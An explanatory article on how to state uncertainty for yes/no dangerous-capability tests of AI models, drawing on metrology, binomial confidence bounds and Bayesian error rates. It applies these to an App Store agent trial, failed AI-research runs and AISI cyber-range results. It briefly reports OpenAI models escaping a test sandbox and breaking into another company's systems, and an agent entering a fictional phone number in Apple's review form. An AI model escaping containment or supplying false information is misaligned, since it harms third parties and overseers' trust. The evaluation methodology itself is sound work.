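# How sure can a pass/fail test of a dangerous AI capability be when it cannot be repeated?

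## Which tests of dangerous capabilities end in a yes or no, and why can they not be repeated at will?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or growing a pathogen. AI companies, government institutes and outside researchers run these tests, often before the public can use the model. Developers and regulators use the results to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. This is a level of capability, set in advance, at which they require stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the model or a delay to its release.

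*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a threshold as a gate beyond which a specified harmful outcome becomes feasible for a specified actor. It describes the actor's resources as rungs on a ladder up to the gate. The actor already has some of them (money, training, materials, staff), and an AI model may add others. The same model can therefore bring a well-equipped laboratory up to the gate and leave a novice far below it. This kind of threshold differs slightly from the capability threshold described above, which concerns the model alone, and the difference matters a good deal for what a test result can mean.

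Many capability tests consist of hundreds of short questions and are scored as a percentage. Others end in a yes or no, such as whether an agent (a model that works through a task on its own, with tools) took control of a network, or whether a volunteer with a model's help recovered a virus. These long, single-outcome tests are messier and harder to score, but they matter more now that the strongest models get nearly all the short questions right. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, cite a statement by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, that its Claude Mythos Preview "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations".

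Some vocabulary is needed. Anthropic defines a task as a single test with set inputs and success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at it. A trial runs from the start of the attempt to the scored outcome. The company runs several trials per task because a model's output varies from run to run, and that variation is where probability comes in. The success probability, written p, is the chance that one trial succeeds under fixed conditions, meaning the same model, instructions, tools, budget and scoring. "Success" always means the model's success at the dangerous task, however unwelcome that is. (People also speak of a model "passing" such a test. The word is best avoided, since it could equally mean that the testers judged the model safe.)

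### Three claims that one result may have to support

Suppose an agent gets one trial on a cyber range, which is a simulated company network for practising attacks, and takes the network over. Someone who reads that result might draw any of these conclusions:

- The existence claim: the model can do this task at least once.
- The rate claim: the model does this task with probability p, for some stated value of p.
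- The harm claim: the model would enable harm in the world, through a user or on its own.

One success is enough for the existence claim, provided that the scoring was right and the agent did the work itself. It shows that p is above zero. One failure is much weaker evidence in the other direction. Kapoor and colleagues list mundane things that can stop an agent which has the ability in question: a CAPTCHA, a rate limit, a policy refusal, a web form that responds badly to simulated clicks. Weak elicitation has the same effect. (Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and effort that testers use to draw out the best a model can do.)

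Estimating the model's success rate, p, takes far more evidence than a single success, which would be likely if p were 0.9 and not very surprising if p were 0.2. How much this uncertainty matters depends on whether an attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is about 92 percent when p is 0.05 and k is 50. An attacker who can retry easily and unnoticed may therefore be likely to succeed even with a model that nearly always fails, while an attacker whose first failure raises the alarm has only a 5 percent chance.

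The harm claim also depends on people, materials and institutions, which no score on the task measures. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. But a 153-person wet-lab study with mid-2025 models found no significant effect on finishing the laboratory work. Even if a model has a high probability of success at a task, the actor may fall short of the gate for lack of equipment such as centrifuges. Conversely, a low probability of success may be enough for a state laboratory if the model supplies an idea that the laboratory can check for itself.

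### A yes: one app in the App Store

Kapoor and colleagues use the term "open-world evaluation" for tests in which an agent works on a long, real-world task and people then closely study what it did. They offer five rough criteria: a live setting with real users or services; a task that would take a person days or weeks; only one task or a handful; permission for humans to step in at obstacles unrelated to the ability under test; and close reading of the agent's logs instead of a single average score. No single criterion is decisive, so they count an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler, even though it ran in a sandbox.

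Their own first experiment tested whether an agent could build a simple iPhone app and get it published in Apple's App Store. Writing the code was the easy part. They were more interested in whether the agent could handle the bureaucracy, which involved signing certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy at a public address, compliance questionnaires and a review by Apple, which the agent did not control. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working), with a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. The experiment counted as a success if the app was published. The number of human interventions was a secondary measure.

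Setup took about eight person-hours and $50. The researchers then did two dry runs, stopping both before submission because they did not want to burden Apple's review queue with test apps. In the main run, the agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. The whole trial cost about $991. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking, at first every five minutes, whether Apple had answered.

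So the answer was yes, though that depends on the decision rule, which is fixed beforehand and defines which results count. People intervened five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's requirements or the set-up. One of these was a restart after OpenClaw crashed, and Kapoor and colleagues say that calling the crash an infrastructure fault was a judgement call. The fifth was needed because the agent could not find credentials it already had. Under a rule of "no human help", this trial would count as a failure, and so would every trial by any agent, because Apple's policies require a person at certain steps. The logs also recorded that the agent had entered a fictional phone number in Apple's review form, which a record of the outcome alone would have missed.

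Kapoor and colleagues argue that large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance. If the aim is to find out the best an agent can do, and to warn people before the ability becomes common, a single success under favourable conditions is informative. It also matters little that they had told the agent about the evaluation, because publishing an app shows that the agent can do so, whether or not it knew it was being tested. They took their result seriously enough to notify Apple four weeks before making it public, since spammers might soon submit thousands of apps.

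They list more things that a one-off success cannot show. It may be weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go if the underlying probability of success is low. Results can vary more between runs than between two agents, so single runs cannot be used to rank models. An agent with internet access may have found a solution to the task online, which would be little evidence of its competence at similar tasks. Because the internet keeps growing, running the test again a year later would not repeat it under the same conditions. Where money allows, they recommend reporting success per dollar, or success within k attempts, alongside the best case.

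A single trial of a long task with branches also leaves untested any branch the agent doesn't reach. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the trial did not show how the agent would have handled a rejection, which Kapoor and colleagues consider a plausible point of failure. A second trial might well have included one. Similarly, the low cost of one submission makes it reasonable to infer that spammers could flood the store, but that also depends on how Apple would respond to a flood, which submitting a single breathing app does not test.

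### Two noes: unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an ability that many forecasts of explosive AI progress assume. They obtained two papers that were not yet public and that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about whether a language model's "personas" can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was about how to detect when a certain kind of model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent each paper's central question, but not the paper, and asked it to produce work worthy of a top conference. The papers' authors then graded the agent's work as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this design a shadow evaluation.

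Each main run used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, with six days (a five-day deadline plus a one-day extension), $3,000 of model credit, further credit for computing hardware, and open access to the web. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors rejected both papers. The persona paper scored 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6, and the reviewers rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. Both agents had dropped their more ambitious ideas within hours based on small experiments, and both spent less than half of the $3,000.

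When a model fails a test, someone can object that the testers did not get the best out of it. Kirgis and colleagues take this objection seriously and have some evidence on each side. The set-up plainly made a difference, since two earlier pilot runs without extended reasoning had produced worse papers. But although a fault in OpenClaw forced 14 session resets in one main run and five in the other, the two runs failed in much the same way. As a further check, they reran the detector question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in its maker's own scaffold. That agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days and failed in most of the same ways. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities at frontier AI research.

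The two rejections do little to refute the median forecast made before the runs. Twelve collaborators had estimated the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Their median estimate was 30 percent, and individual answers ranged from 10 percent or less to 95 percent. If the true chance had been 30 percent on each question, two independent trials would still have produced two rejections about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The study's details are more persuasive, because they show that the papers fell far below the bar and that the agents regularly gave up on good ideas too early.

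### What stands in the way of another trial

An AI model is a file, so whoever holds it can start a thousand copies from the same state and delete each one afterwards, without any trial affecting the next. A rocket that explodes in a test, by contrast, can only be replaced by a slightly different one. Copying the model makes short tasks very easy to repeat. Long tests are hard to repeat because they also depend on everything around the model, which nobody can copy.

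Some tests are too expensive to repeat many times. The C compiler experiment took two weeks and about $20,000, so a hundred trials would cost $2 million. But money does not explain why the App Store test had only one trial. The agent could have built and submitted forty apps for what the one full trial cost, but forty near-identical breathing apps would have imposed on Apple's reviewers and presumably changed how they treated the later ones. In many real-world tests, the first attempt likewise changes the target. The extreme case is an accident. CSIS recounts how OpenAI's models, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation that the company disclosed in July 2026, found a way out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The incident is very strong evidence for the existence claim, but no responsible person would run it again to estimate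 p.

Human participants cannot start afresh either, because anyone who has attempted a laboratory procedure with a model's help has learned something and is no longer a novice. Graders are also scarce. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers because they needed experts on the exact question and each review took days.

Testers also use up some tasks. The persona paper has since become public, so an agent with web access could now read the answer, and that test can no longer be used. Publishing a test's details has the same effect more slowly. Kapoor and colleagues expect future agents to find descriptions of their experiments while doing unrelated work. One remedy is to rotate tasks. The benchmark page *Knowledge Work* describes a scheme in which Snorkel AI adds new public tasks about every six months, moves private tasks into the public pool and retires old public ones.

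Time also limits how often a test can be repeated, because a developer who wants an answer before releasing a model has only so many weeks. Six days of agent work followed by several days of grading leaves room for perhaps three rounds in a month. Running several copies of the agent at once doesn't remove this limit, since the same two or three experts must still grade all the work. If testing takes longer, the model tested may no longer be the one that matters. When Kirgis and colleagues published, they were already planning follow-ups with newer models than the one in their main runs.

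### What "again" can mean

Repeating a test can mean at least three things, which reduce different uncertainties. Testers can rerun the same task under the same conditions, or they can run new tasks of the same kind. Another team can also redo the whole study with its own tasks, scaffold, graders and definition of success.

An equation from Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, helps to show the difference. Their complaint is that people treat a test score as a direct measurement of capability, when it is an inference that rests on assumptions. For a model's score φ on test item i they write

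φ_i = θ_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + … + ε_i

Here θ_i is the underlying capability on that item, s(x_i) is the shift caused by how the testers phrased it, r(h) is the shift from technical settings such as the sampling temperature, and g(c) is the shift from context, such as the system prompt. The dots stand for further influences, and ε_i is random error. Jo and Wilson are describing benchmark questions, but the same idea applies to one long task. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, and the error averages out to zero, then the terms before ε_i add up to p, the probability of success under those exact conditions.

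Rerunning a task averages away only ε_i. A hundred reruns would give a good estimate of p for one phrasing, one scaffold and one budget, but that estimate would still include all the shifts. Metrologists call a statistical estimate of uncertainty from such repeats a Type A evaluation, and an estimate reached any other way Type B. Strict reruns are rarer than a count of runs suggests. Kirgis and colleagues report five runs: two pilots, two main runs and a check with a second model. No two share both the question and the conditions, so none is a strict rerun of another. The agreement among them is reassuring about the pattern of failure, but it provides no estimate of p for either question.

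Repeating a test with new tasks checks whether a result was peculiar to one task. Kirgis and colleagues describe their design as repeatable in this sense, since any unpublished paper with willing authors can serve as the next test case. But each new task has its own difficulty, so failing five different tasks supports a different conclusion from failing one task five times.

Of the three, only redoing the whole study exposes the testers' own choices, which can matter a great deal. NeurIPS tried this on its own reviewing in 2014 and 2021 by having two separate committees judge the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues recount that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second attempt. A single panel's yes or no therefore depends partly on who is on the panel. The two shadow evaluations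 scored 2 and 1 out of 6, so their results depend less on the choice of panel than a borderline result would. Still, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, they had answered the same questions in their own way, and some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all of this and invite other experts to judge the released material. Outsiders can regrade it for very little money, but this repeats only the judging and adds no trials.

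## What do "Type A" and "Type B" uncertainty mean, and do they apply to a yes/no result?

Metrologists, who study measurement itself, have a standard way of stating how far a result might be off. In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures, the highest authority in the field, recognised that laboratories had no common method and asked for one. Of 32 national laboratories sent a questionnaire, 21 had replied by early 1979, and almost all of those wanted a shared procedure but disagreed on what it should be. Experts from 11 laboratories drafted a short recommendation in 1980, and a full guide followed. Its present form is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of eight international organisations. Most people call it the GUM, after its subtitle, *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*.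 NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adopted the same approach as policy in October 1992 and explains it in its Technical Note 1297.

The measurand is the quantity that a test is meant to determine. JCGM defines uncertainty as the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the measurand, given the result. Uncertainty usually has several components, and each should be expressed as a standard deviation, called a standard uncertainty. A Type A evaluation finds this standard deviation by statistical analysis of a series of observations. A Type B evaluation finds it by any other means, such as earlier data, a manufacturer's specification, a calibration report or general experience with the instrument. Combining all the components gives the combined standard uncertainty.

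The letters describe how someone arrived at a figure, whereas "random" and "systematic" describe the error itself. A random error varies unpredictably from reading to reading, while a systematic error pushes every reading the same way. People often treat the two classifications as the same, but the 1980 recommendation, which JCGM reprints, states that they do not always match and advises against the phrase "systematic uncertainty". In a worked example from the guide's annexes, on the website of ISO (the International Organization for Standardization), a laboratory compares two length gauges using an instrument whose calibration certificate gives an uncertainty "due to random errors" of ±0.01 micrometres. The error is random, but the evaluation is Type B because the laboratory took the figure from a certificate. Conversely, someone who measures one rod with ten different instruments and analyses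 the scatter has made a Type A evaluation of an error that is systematic for each instrument. The guide states, in a clause that isobudgets' *Type A and Type B Uncertainty* quotes, that the division exists "for convenience of discussion only".

### One rod, measured five times

Suppose someone measures a metal rod five times with a caliper and reads 50.02, 50.00, 50.03, 49.99 and 50.01 mm. The mean is 50.01 mm. Piano (2026), in *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty*, gives the usual formula for the standard deviation of n readings:

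s = √[ Σ(x_i − x̄)² / (n − 1) ]

Here s, the spread of single readings, is 0.016 mm. The mean of five readings varies less than a single reading, and its standard uncertainty, which is the Type A component, is s/√5, or 0.0071 mm.

The caliper itself might also be off. Its maker guarantees that it is accurate to within ±0.02 mm but doesn't say which values in that range are more likely. More readings with the same caliper would not reveal such an offset. NIST's *Type B Evaluation of Standard Uncertainty*, the relevant section of the technical note, by default treats every value in the range as equally probable. A flat distribution of half-width a has a variance of a²/3, so its standard deviation is a/√3. With a = 0.02 mm, the Type B component is 0.0115 mm.

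If the components are independent, their variances add, and the combined standard uncertainty is the square root of the sum of squares:

u_c = √(0.0071² + 0.0115²) = 0.0135 mm

Engineers usually double this figure to get a range that should contain the true value with about 95 percent confidence. The result is 50.01 ± 0.03 mm.

The same sum shows where further effort would be useful. Taking five hundred readings instead of five would cut the Type A component to a tenth of its size, but would reduce the total only from 0.0135 to 0.0116 mm, because extra readings don't change the caliper's possible offset. Using a better caliper would reduce the total much more.

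The Type B component depends heavily on what people mean by a range. NIST converts "plus or minus a" to a standard uncertainty of 0.58a if the value is practically certain to lie inside the range, 0.41a if values near the middle are also more likely (a triangular distribution), and 1.48a if the value has only an even chance of lying inside. Two experts who both say "plus or minus 0.02" may therefore differ by a factor of more than 2.5 in the uncertainty they mean, which is one reason expert elicitation has its own methods.

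It is tempting to think of the Type A figure as hard data and the Type B figure as a guess. With few readings, that can be the wrong way round. The standard deviation s is itself an estimate, and another five readings would give a different one. For normally distributed readings, this is how much s scatters between one set of readings and the next, as a share of its average value:

| Number of readings | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
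|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter of s | 76% | 52% | 36% | 24% | 16% | 10% |

Two readings give a very poor estimate of the spread, so NIST warns that Type A evaluations from limited data are "not necessarily more reliable than soundly based Type B evaluations". Under the 1980 recommendation, people should also report the degrees of freedom with each Type A figure (n − 1 in this example), so that readers can see how little data it is based on. With one reading, there are zero degrees of freedom, and s is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

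### A success has no plus or minus

Whether an agent took over the network is what metrologists call a nominal property, meaning that it puts things into categories and has no magnitude. Blood group is another example. Lengths, by contrast, have an order, a unit and distances between them. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, discuss the standard documents in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*. They explain that the GUM and its supplements deal almost entirely with quantities, and that the accompanying vocabulary, the VIM, explicitly excludes nominal properties from "measurement" and uses the word "examination" instead.

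A standard deviation describes distances from a mean, and categories have neither. Their only typical value is the mode, the most common category. It therefore makes no sense to report "success ± 0.2", and there is no standard deviation to combine with a component like the caliper's a/√3. Ruisánchez, Rius and colleagues (2003) likewise argued in *Uncertainty of results in routine qualitative analysis* that the uncertainty of a yes/no chemical test result cannot be an interval around the result, but can be the probability of a wrong decision.

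Writing 1 for success and 0 for failure looks like a way out. The formula for s then gives no answer for one trial, and for three failures it gives a bad one. The mean is 0, every deviation from it is 0, and so s is 0, as if three failures had proved that the model can never succeed. (Binomial bounds, which statisticians use for counts of successes, avoid this.)

Metrologists have not settled this question. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) has a new chapter on nominal properties, with an entry for "examination uncertainty". Voting on the draft was due to run from 21 April to 14 July 2026. Even the definition of measurement uncertainty is in dispute. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) report a proposal to redefine it as the doubt about a measurand's value that remains after measuring. At a webinar in July 2025, about two thirds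 of some 450 respondents favoured the change, but half also wanted more justification for it, and the draft kept the old definition. After holding a workshop on AI in November 2025, the working group responsible for the GUM reported, among other lessons, that uncertainty matters in AI classification and examination tasks.

Until metrologists agree, anyone who wants to attach an uncertainty to a yes/no result can look for a quantity underlying the outcome or state how often the test gives the wrong answer.

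### A quantity behind the outcome

According to the GUM's opening clauses, some phenomena can be represented only by a distribution of values, and the measurands are then the quantities that describe that distribution. Repeated trials of an AI model on one task fit this description. If the trials are independent, the success probability p describes their distribution completely, so p can be the measurand. Each outcome is then a very coarse reading of p, since it can only be 0 or 1.

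The measurand still needs a careful definition. JCGM gives the example of a steel bar about a metre long. To state its length to the nearest micrometre, one has to specify the temperature and pressure, and perhaps how the bar rests on its supports. These details don't matter if the length is only needed to the nearest millimetre. Likewise, the definition of p has to specify the fixed conditions of the trial. If testers leave some of them open, they have not defined a single quantity, and the vagueness is a component of the uncertainty, which can be large. In the App Store trial, whether p was zero depended entirely on the rule about human help.

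Once p is the measurand, the a/√3 rule applies again. If all we know is that p lies between 0 and 1, and we treat every value as equally likely, the half-width a is 0.5, so the standard uncertainty is 0.29. Updating on a single failed trial with Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability given new evidence) reduces this only to 0.24.

Plus-or-minus figures work badly when p is close to 0 or 1, though, and many tests of dangerous capabilities sit close to 0. If p is about 0.03 and a change in the wording of the task might shift it by 0.1 either way, the range extends below zero, which is impossible. A common remedy comes from educational testing. Give the model a capability level θ and the task a difficulty b, and let

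p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Both θ and b can take any value, so shifts can be added without leaving the scale. If p is 0.05, making the task one unit easier raises p to about 0.13, and making it one unit harder lowers p to about 0.02. A capability threshold becomes a point on the θ scale.

This makes an AI test resemble what metrologists call conformity assessment. In an example from Bilson and colleagues, a laboratory measures the mercury in a sample of industrial water, compares it with a fixed limit and can state the probability that the sample conforms. But the laboratory has a reading of the mercury concentration, while AI testers see only a yes or no. Because the formula contains only the difference between the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty b, a single failure fits a weak model on a moderate task just as well as a strong model on a very hard one. Someone has to judge the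 task's difficulty from other evidence, and any conclusion about the model's ability from a single trial depends mostly on that Type B judgement.

### How often the test gives the wrong answer

Chemists often need to know whether a substance is present rather than how much of it there is, as when they test an athlete for banned substances or fire debris for accelerant. Eurachem, a European network for analytical chemistry, and its sister organisation CITAC published a guide to such yes/no tests in 2021, *Assessment of performance and uncertainty in qualitative chemical analysis*. In the guide, a test's reliability is judged by its false response rates. The false-positive rate is the share of samples without the substance that test positive, and the false-negative rate is the share of samples with the substance that test negative.

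In a dangerous-capability evaluation, a false positive occurs when a model that lacks the capability succeeds, perhaps because it found the solution online or the grader made a mistake. A false negative occurs when a model that has the capability fails, perhaps because of weak elicitation, an unrelated obstacle or bad luck on that run.

The two rates together give a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable a result is if the model has the capability than if it lacks it. *Quantifying uncertainty in qualitative analysis*, an earlier perspective article, recommends Bayes' theorem for this purpose because it accounts for both kinds of error in a single number. Suppose a test has a false-negative rate of 40 percent and a false-positive rate of 2 percent (both invented numbers). A success is then 0.60/0.02 = 30 times as probable from a capable model as from an incapable one. For a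 failure, the ratio is 0.40/0.98, or about 0.41. If the testers gave the capability a 20 percent chance beforehand, one success should raise this to 88 percent, and one failure should lower it to 9 percent.

The starting figure matters a good deal. If the testers had given the capability a 1 percent chance, the same success would have raised that to only 23 percent. *Should Gabriel visit Maria?*, a Eurachem leaflet on Bayes' theorem, explains that the chance that someone with a positive COVID test is infected depends on how common the infection is, as well as on how good the test is. For a new AI model, there is no comparable population in which to count how common the capability is, so the starting figure is a judgement.

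The error rates are also hard to obtain. A chemist can run the method on samples of known content, but low error rates are still hard to measure in practice, as Eurachem discusses. Measuring them can take an unfeasible number of tests, according to *Eurachem/CITAC guide on assessing the performance and uncertainty in qualitative chemical analysis*, a short notice about the guide. For some instruments, chemists can simulate the signal instead. Testers of AI models have no comparable simulation of how a model fails, and no set of models known to have a dangerous capability. They could run the test on old, weak models to look for false positives, and they could check with human experts that the task is possible, but neither check would measure how often a capable model fails.

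Testers also have to say what value of p counts as having the capability before they can call a result a false negative. A sample either contains the banned substance or doesn't (at least above some concentration), but a model that succeeds in one trial out of twenty has the capability in one sense and lacks it in another. So even someone who wants to report only error rates needs a quantity.

Chemists do not routinely report an uncertainty for yes/no results. The accreditation standard for their laboratories does not currently require one, and Eurachem takes no position on whether laboratories should routinely report one.

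Bilson and colleagues propose a more general approach for machine-learning classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. The classifier should give a probability for every category, not just name the most likely one. This list of probabilities describes uncertainty about a category as a distribution curve describes uncertainty about a length. The list can also be reduced to a single number for the uncertainty, and the paper compares seven formulas for doing so. All seven give 0 for complete certainty and 1 when all the categories are equally likely, but their results differ in between. If one category has a probability of 75 percent and another 25 percent, the results range from 0.33 to 0.81. Bilson and colleagues therefore prefer to use the whole list in any later calculation. With two categories this is easy, because one probability determines the other, and there is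 little reason to report anything else.

However, a capability test involves two yes/no questions: whether the model will succeed on the next trial, and whether its probability of success, p, exceeds a threshold. Suppose thousands of trials had shown p to be almost exactly 0.5. The outcome of the next trial would be as uncertain as possible, but there would be no doubt that p exceeds 0.1. If the threshold is 0.1, a developer needs to know the probability that p exceeds it, and a formula applied to the trial's outcome would be misleading.

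### Sorting the errors of an AI capability test

Bilson and colleagues list five sources of uncertainty in a classifier's output, including errors in its training data and the choice of model. Their classifier is the measuring instrument, but in a capability test the AI model is what's being tested, and the instrument is the task together with its scoring. The list would therefore fit an automated grader that sorts trials into successes and failures, but it does not transfer directly to the whole test. The main sources of error in the whole test sort roughly as follows.

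| Source of error | Type A evaluation, if testers can | Type B evaluation, from |
|---|---|---|
| Chance variation between runs | rerun the same task | success rates on similar but shorter tasks |
| Scoring | have several graders score the same work | a grader's record on known cases |
| Wording, scaffold and settings | vary them and rerun | experience with earlier models |
| Choice of task | run many tasks of the same kind | experts' views of the task's difficulty |
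| Weak elicitation | compare several independent attempts at elicitation | past gains from extra effort |
| Solution available online | compare published tasks with fresh ones | the agent's logs |
| Difference between the test and real use | run field trials, which are rarely possible | knowledge of users, materials and institutions |

Every row has an entry in both columns because the type depends on how the testers evaluate the uncertainty. Even chance variation between runs needs a Type B evaluation if there is only one trial. The type can also change when someone else reuses a figure. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, it made a Type A evaluation of how much panels disagree. Anyone who uses that figure to estimate the uncertainty of one panel's verdict on an AI-written paper is making a Type B evaluation.

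Scoring is usually the easiest source of uncertainty to evaluate by Type A methods, since several people can grade the same piece of work without another trial. NIST recommends varying everything that affects the quantity being measured as far as practicable, so that uncertainties rest on observed data where possible. For a long test, that would mean using some of the budget to vary the wording or scaffold, perhaps on a shorter version of the task, rather than using it all on identical reruns.

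A large sample doesn't protect against a change of conditions. Bilson and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise types of land, such as forest and cropland, in satellite images of a 20-kilometre square in Scotland, using a tenth of the usable pixels from June 2020. It was wrong on 1.2 percent of the remaining pixels from that date, which numbered about 170,000. On pixels of the same area from June 2021, it was wrong 5.7 percent of the time. Sampling error could hardly explain a gap of that size, and more testing on the 2020 image would not have revealed it. The problem is worse in the last row of the table, because a test differs from an attack much more than the June 2020 conditions differed from those in June 2021.

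Before applying the root-sum-of-squares rule to this table, testers should also check two assumptions behind it. The first is that they have corrected for every significant systematic effect they know of, so that the remaining error is as likely to be high as low. Many errors in capability tests are lopsided. Weak elicitation, refusals and broken tools all make the model look less capable than it is, so a plus-or-minus range around the raw result would be centred too low. If testers believe that weak elicitation has lowered p by between 0 and 0.2, with all values in that range equally likely, they should first add 0.1 to their estimate and then include a standard uncertainty of 0.1/√3, or about 0.06.

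The other assumption is that the errors are independent. A team in a hurry is likely to write a poor prompt and build a poor scaffold, so these errors tend to occur together. Two independent components of 0.1 each combine to 0.14, but if they are perfectly correlated, they combine to 0.2. Piano gives a longer formula for correlated components, with an extra term for each correlated pair. To use it, testers need to know how strongly the errors are correlated, which they can only estimate by judgement when they have one trial.

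## What can one, three or ten trials show by statistics alone?

When testers can rerun a task under the same conditions, they can make a Type A evaluation of p, the success probability, by counting successes. They rule out values of p that would have made the observed count very unlikely, rather than calculating a standard deviation. This works even with one trial, although one trial rules out very little.

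### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model attempts a task n times and never succeeds. Each trial fails with probability 1 − p, so if the trials are independent, the chance of this zero-success result is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the smaller that chance. Now choose a small probability α, usually 0.05, and find the value of p at which the chance of n failures is exactly α. Solving (1 − p)^n = α gives an upper limit:

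p_max = 1 − α^(1/n)

If p were above the limit, n failures in a row would happen less than 5 percent of the time. The limit is a 95 percent confidence bound, meaning that the procedure for computing it would be wrong in at most 5 percent of repeated uses. This does not mean that p has a 95 percent chance of being below the limit for this particular model, because that chance also depends on what was known about the model before the test.

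| Failures in a row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 59 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for p | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.095 | 0.0495 | 0.030 |
| Approximation 3/n | – | – | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.051 | 0.030 |

After a single failure, the upper limit on the model's success rate equals the confidence level, so it is 0.95 at 95 percent confidence and 0.80 at 80 percent. One failure is therefore compatible with a model that nearly always succeeds. At 95 percent confidence, ten failures with no successes are compatible with a model that succeeds a quarter of the time, and it takes 59 to bring the limit below 0.05.

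The last row of the table is the "rule of three", which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out for doctors in a 1983 article on what to conclude when nothing has gone wrong. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the equation reduces to np = 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reading about an operation with no reported complications, provided it had been done on more than 30 patients. With fewer trials the rule is too cautious, and for one or two it gives a probability above 1, but the exact formula is hardly more work.

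A developer may care less about p than about what an attacker could do with several attempts. The upper limit is the value of p at which n failures in a row have a 5 percent chance, so at that limit the chance of at least one success in the next n attempts is 95 percent, for any n. After ten failures, testers therefore cannot exclude, at 95 percent confidence, a 95 percent chance that an attacker with ten attempts succeeds. The same is true of a thousand failures and a thousand attempts. To show at the same confidence that the attacker's chance is below 5 percent, testers need about 58 failures for every attempt the attacker will make.

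That is the worst case the data allow, but they don't require anyone to believe it. If every value of p had seemed equally likely before the test, then after n failures the chance of at least one success in the next n attempts would be n/(2n + 1). This is a third after one failure and just under a half after many, which is still hardly reassuring.

### Why one success counts for more than one failure

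One success is no better than one failure as evidence about the success rate p. In a single trial, a success gives a lower limit for p of 0.05, and a failure gives an upper limit of 0.95. A success is more useful for testing the claims people make, because one genuine success refutes the claim that the model cannot do the task, while one failure refutes only the claim that it always succeeds, which hardly anyone makes.

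Suppose a tester gives a 50 percent chance to p being exactly zero and spreads the other 50 percent evenly over values from 0 to 1. The chance that the model cannot do the task rises to 67 percent after one failure, 80 percent after three and 92 percent after ten, but a success at any point reduces it to zero.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, observe that evaluators readily produce evidence that a model can do something but rarely produce rigorous evidence that it can't. They propose replacing "cannot" with the claim that the model's success rate p is below some stated rate p₀, a claim that enough failures can support. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities at all. The two positions are compatible because repeated failures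 limit p under the tested conditions, but not what the same model would do with better elicitation.

### Ten attempts at a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has repeated one long attack often enough to show how much can be learned from ten trials. The attack takes place on The Last Ones, a cyber range with about 20 machines. The agent starts without credentials and has to reach a protected database, which takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

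In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model had succeeded in 6 of 10.

When some trials succeed and others fail, the same reasoning gives a limit on each side. For 3 of 10, the lower limit is the value of p at which three or more successes would have only a 2.5 percent chance. The upper limit is the value at which three or fewer would have only a 2.5 percent chance. Statisticians call the range between them the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval. AISI's published counts give these intervals:

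| Model and range | Successes | 95% interval for p |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview, first version, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

(The upper limit for 0 of 10 is 31 percent here and 26 percent in the earlier table because a two-sided interval keeps only 2.5 percent for each side.)

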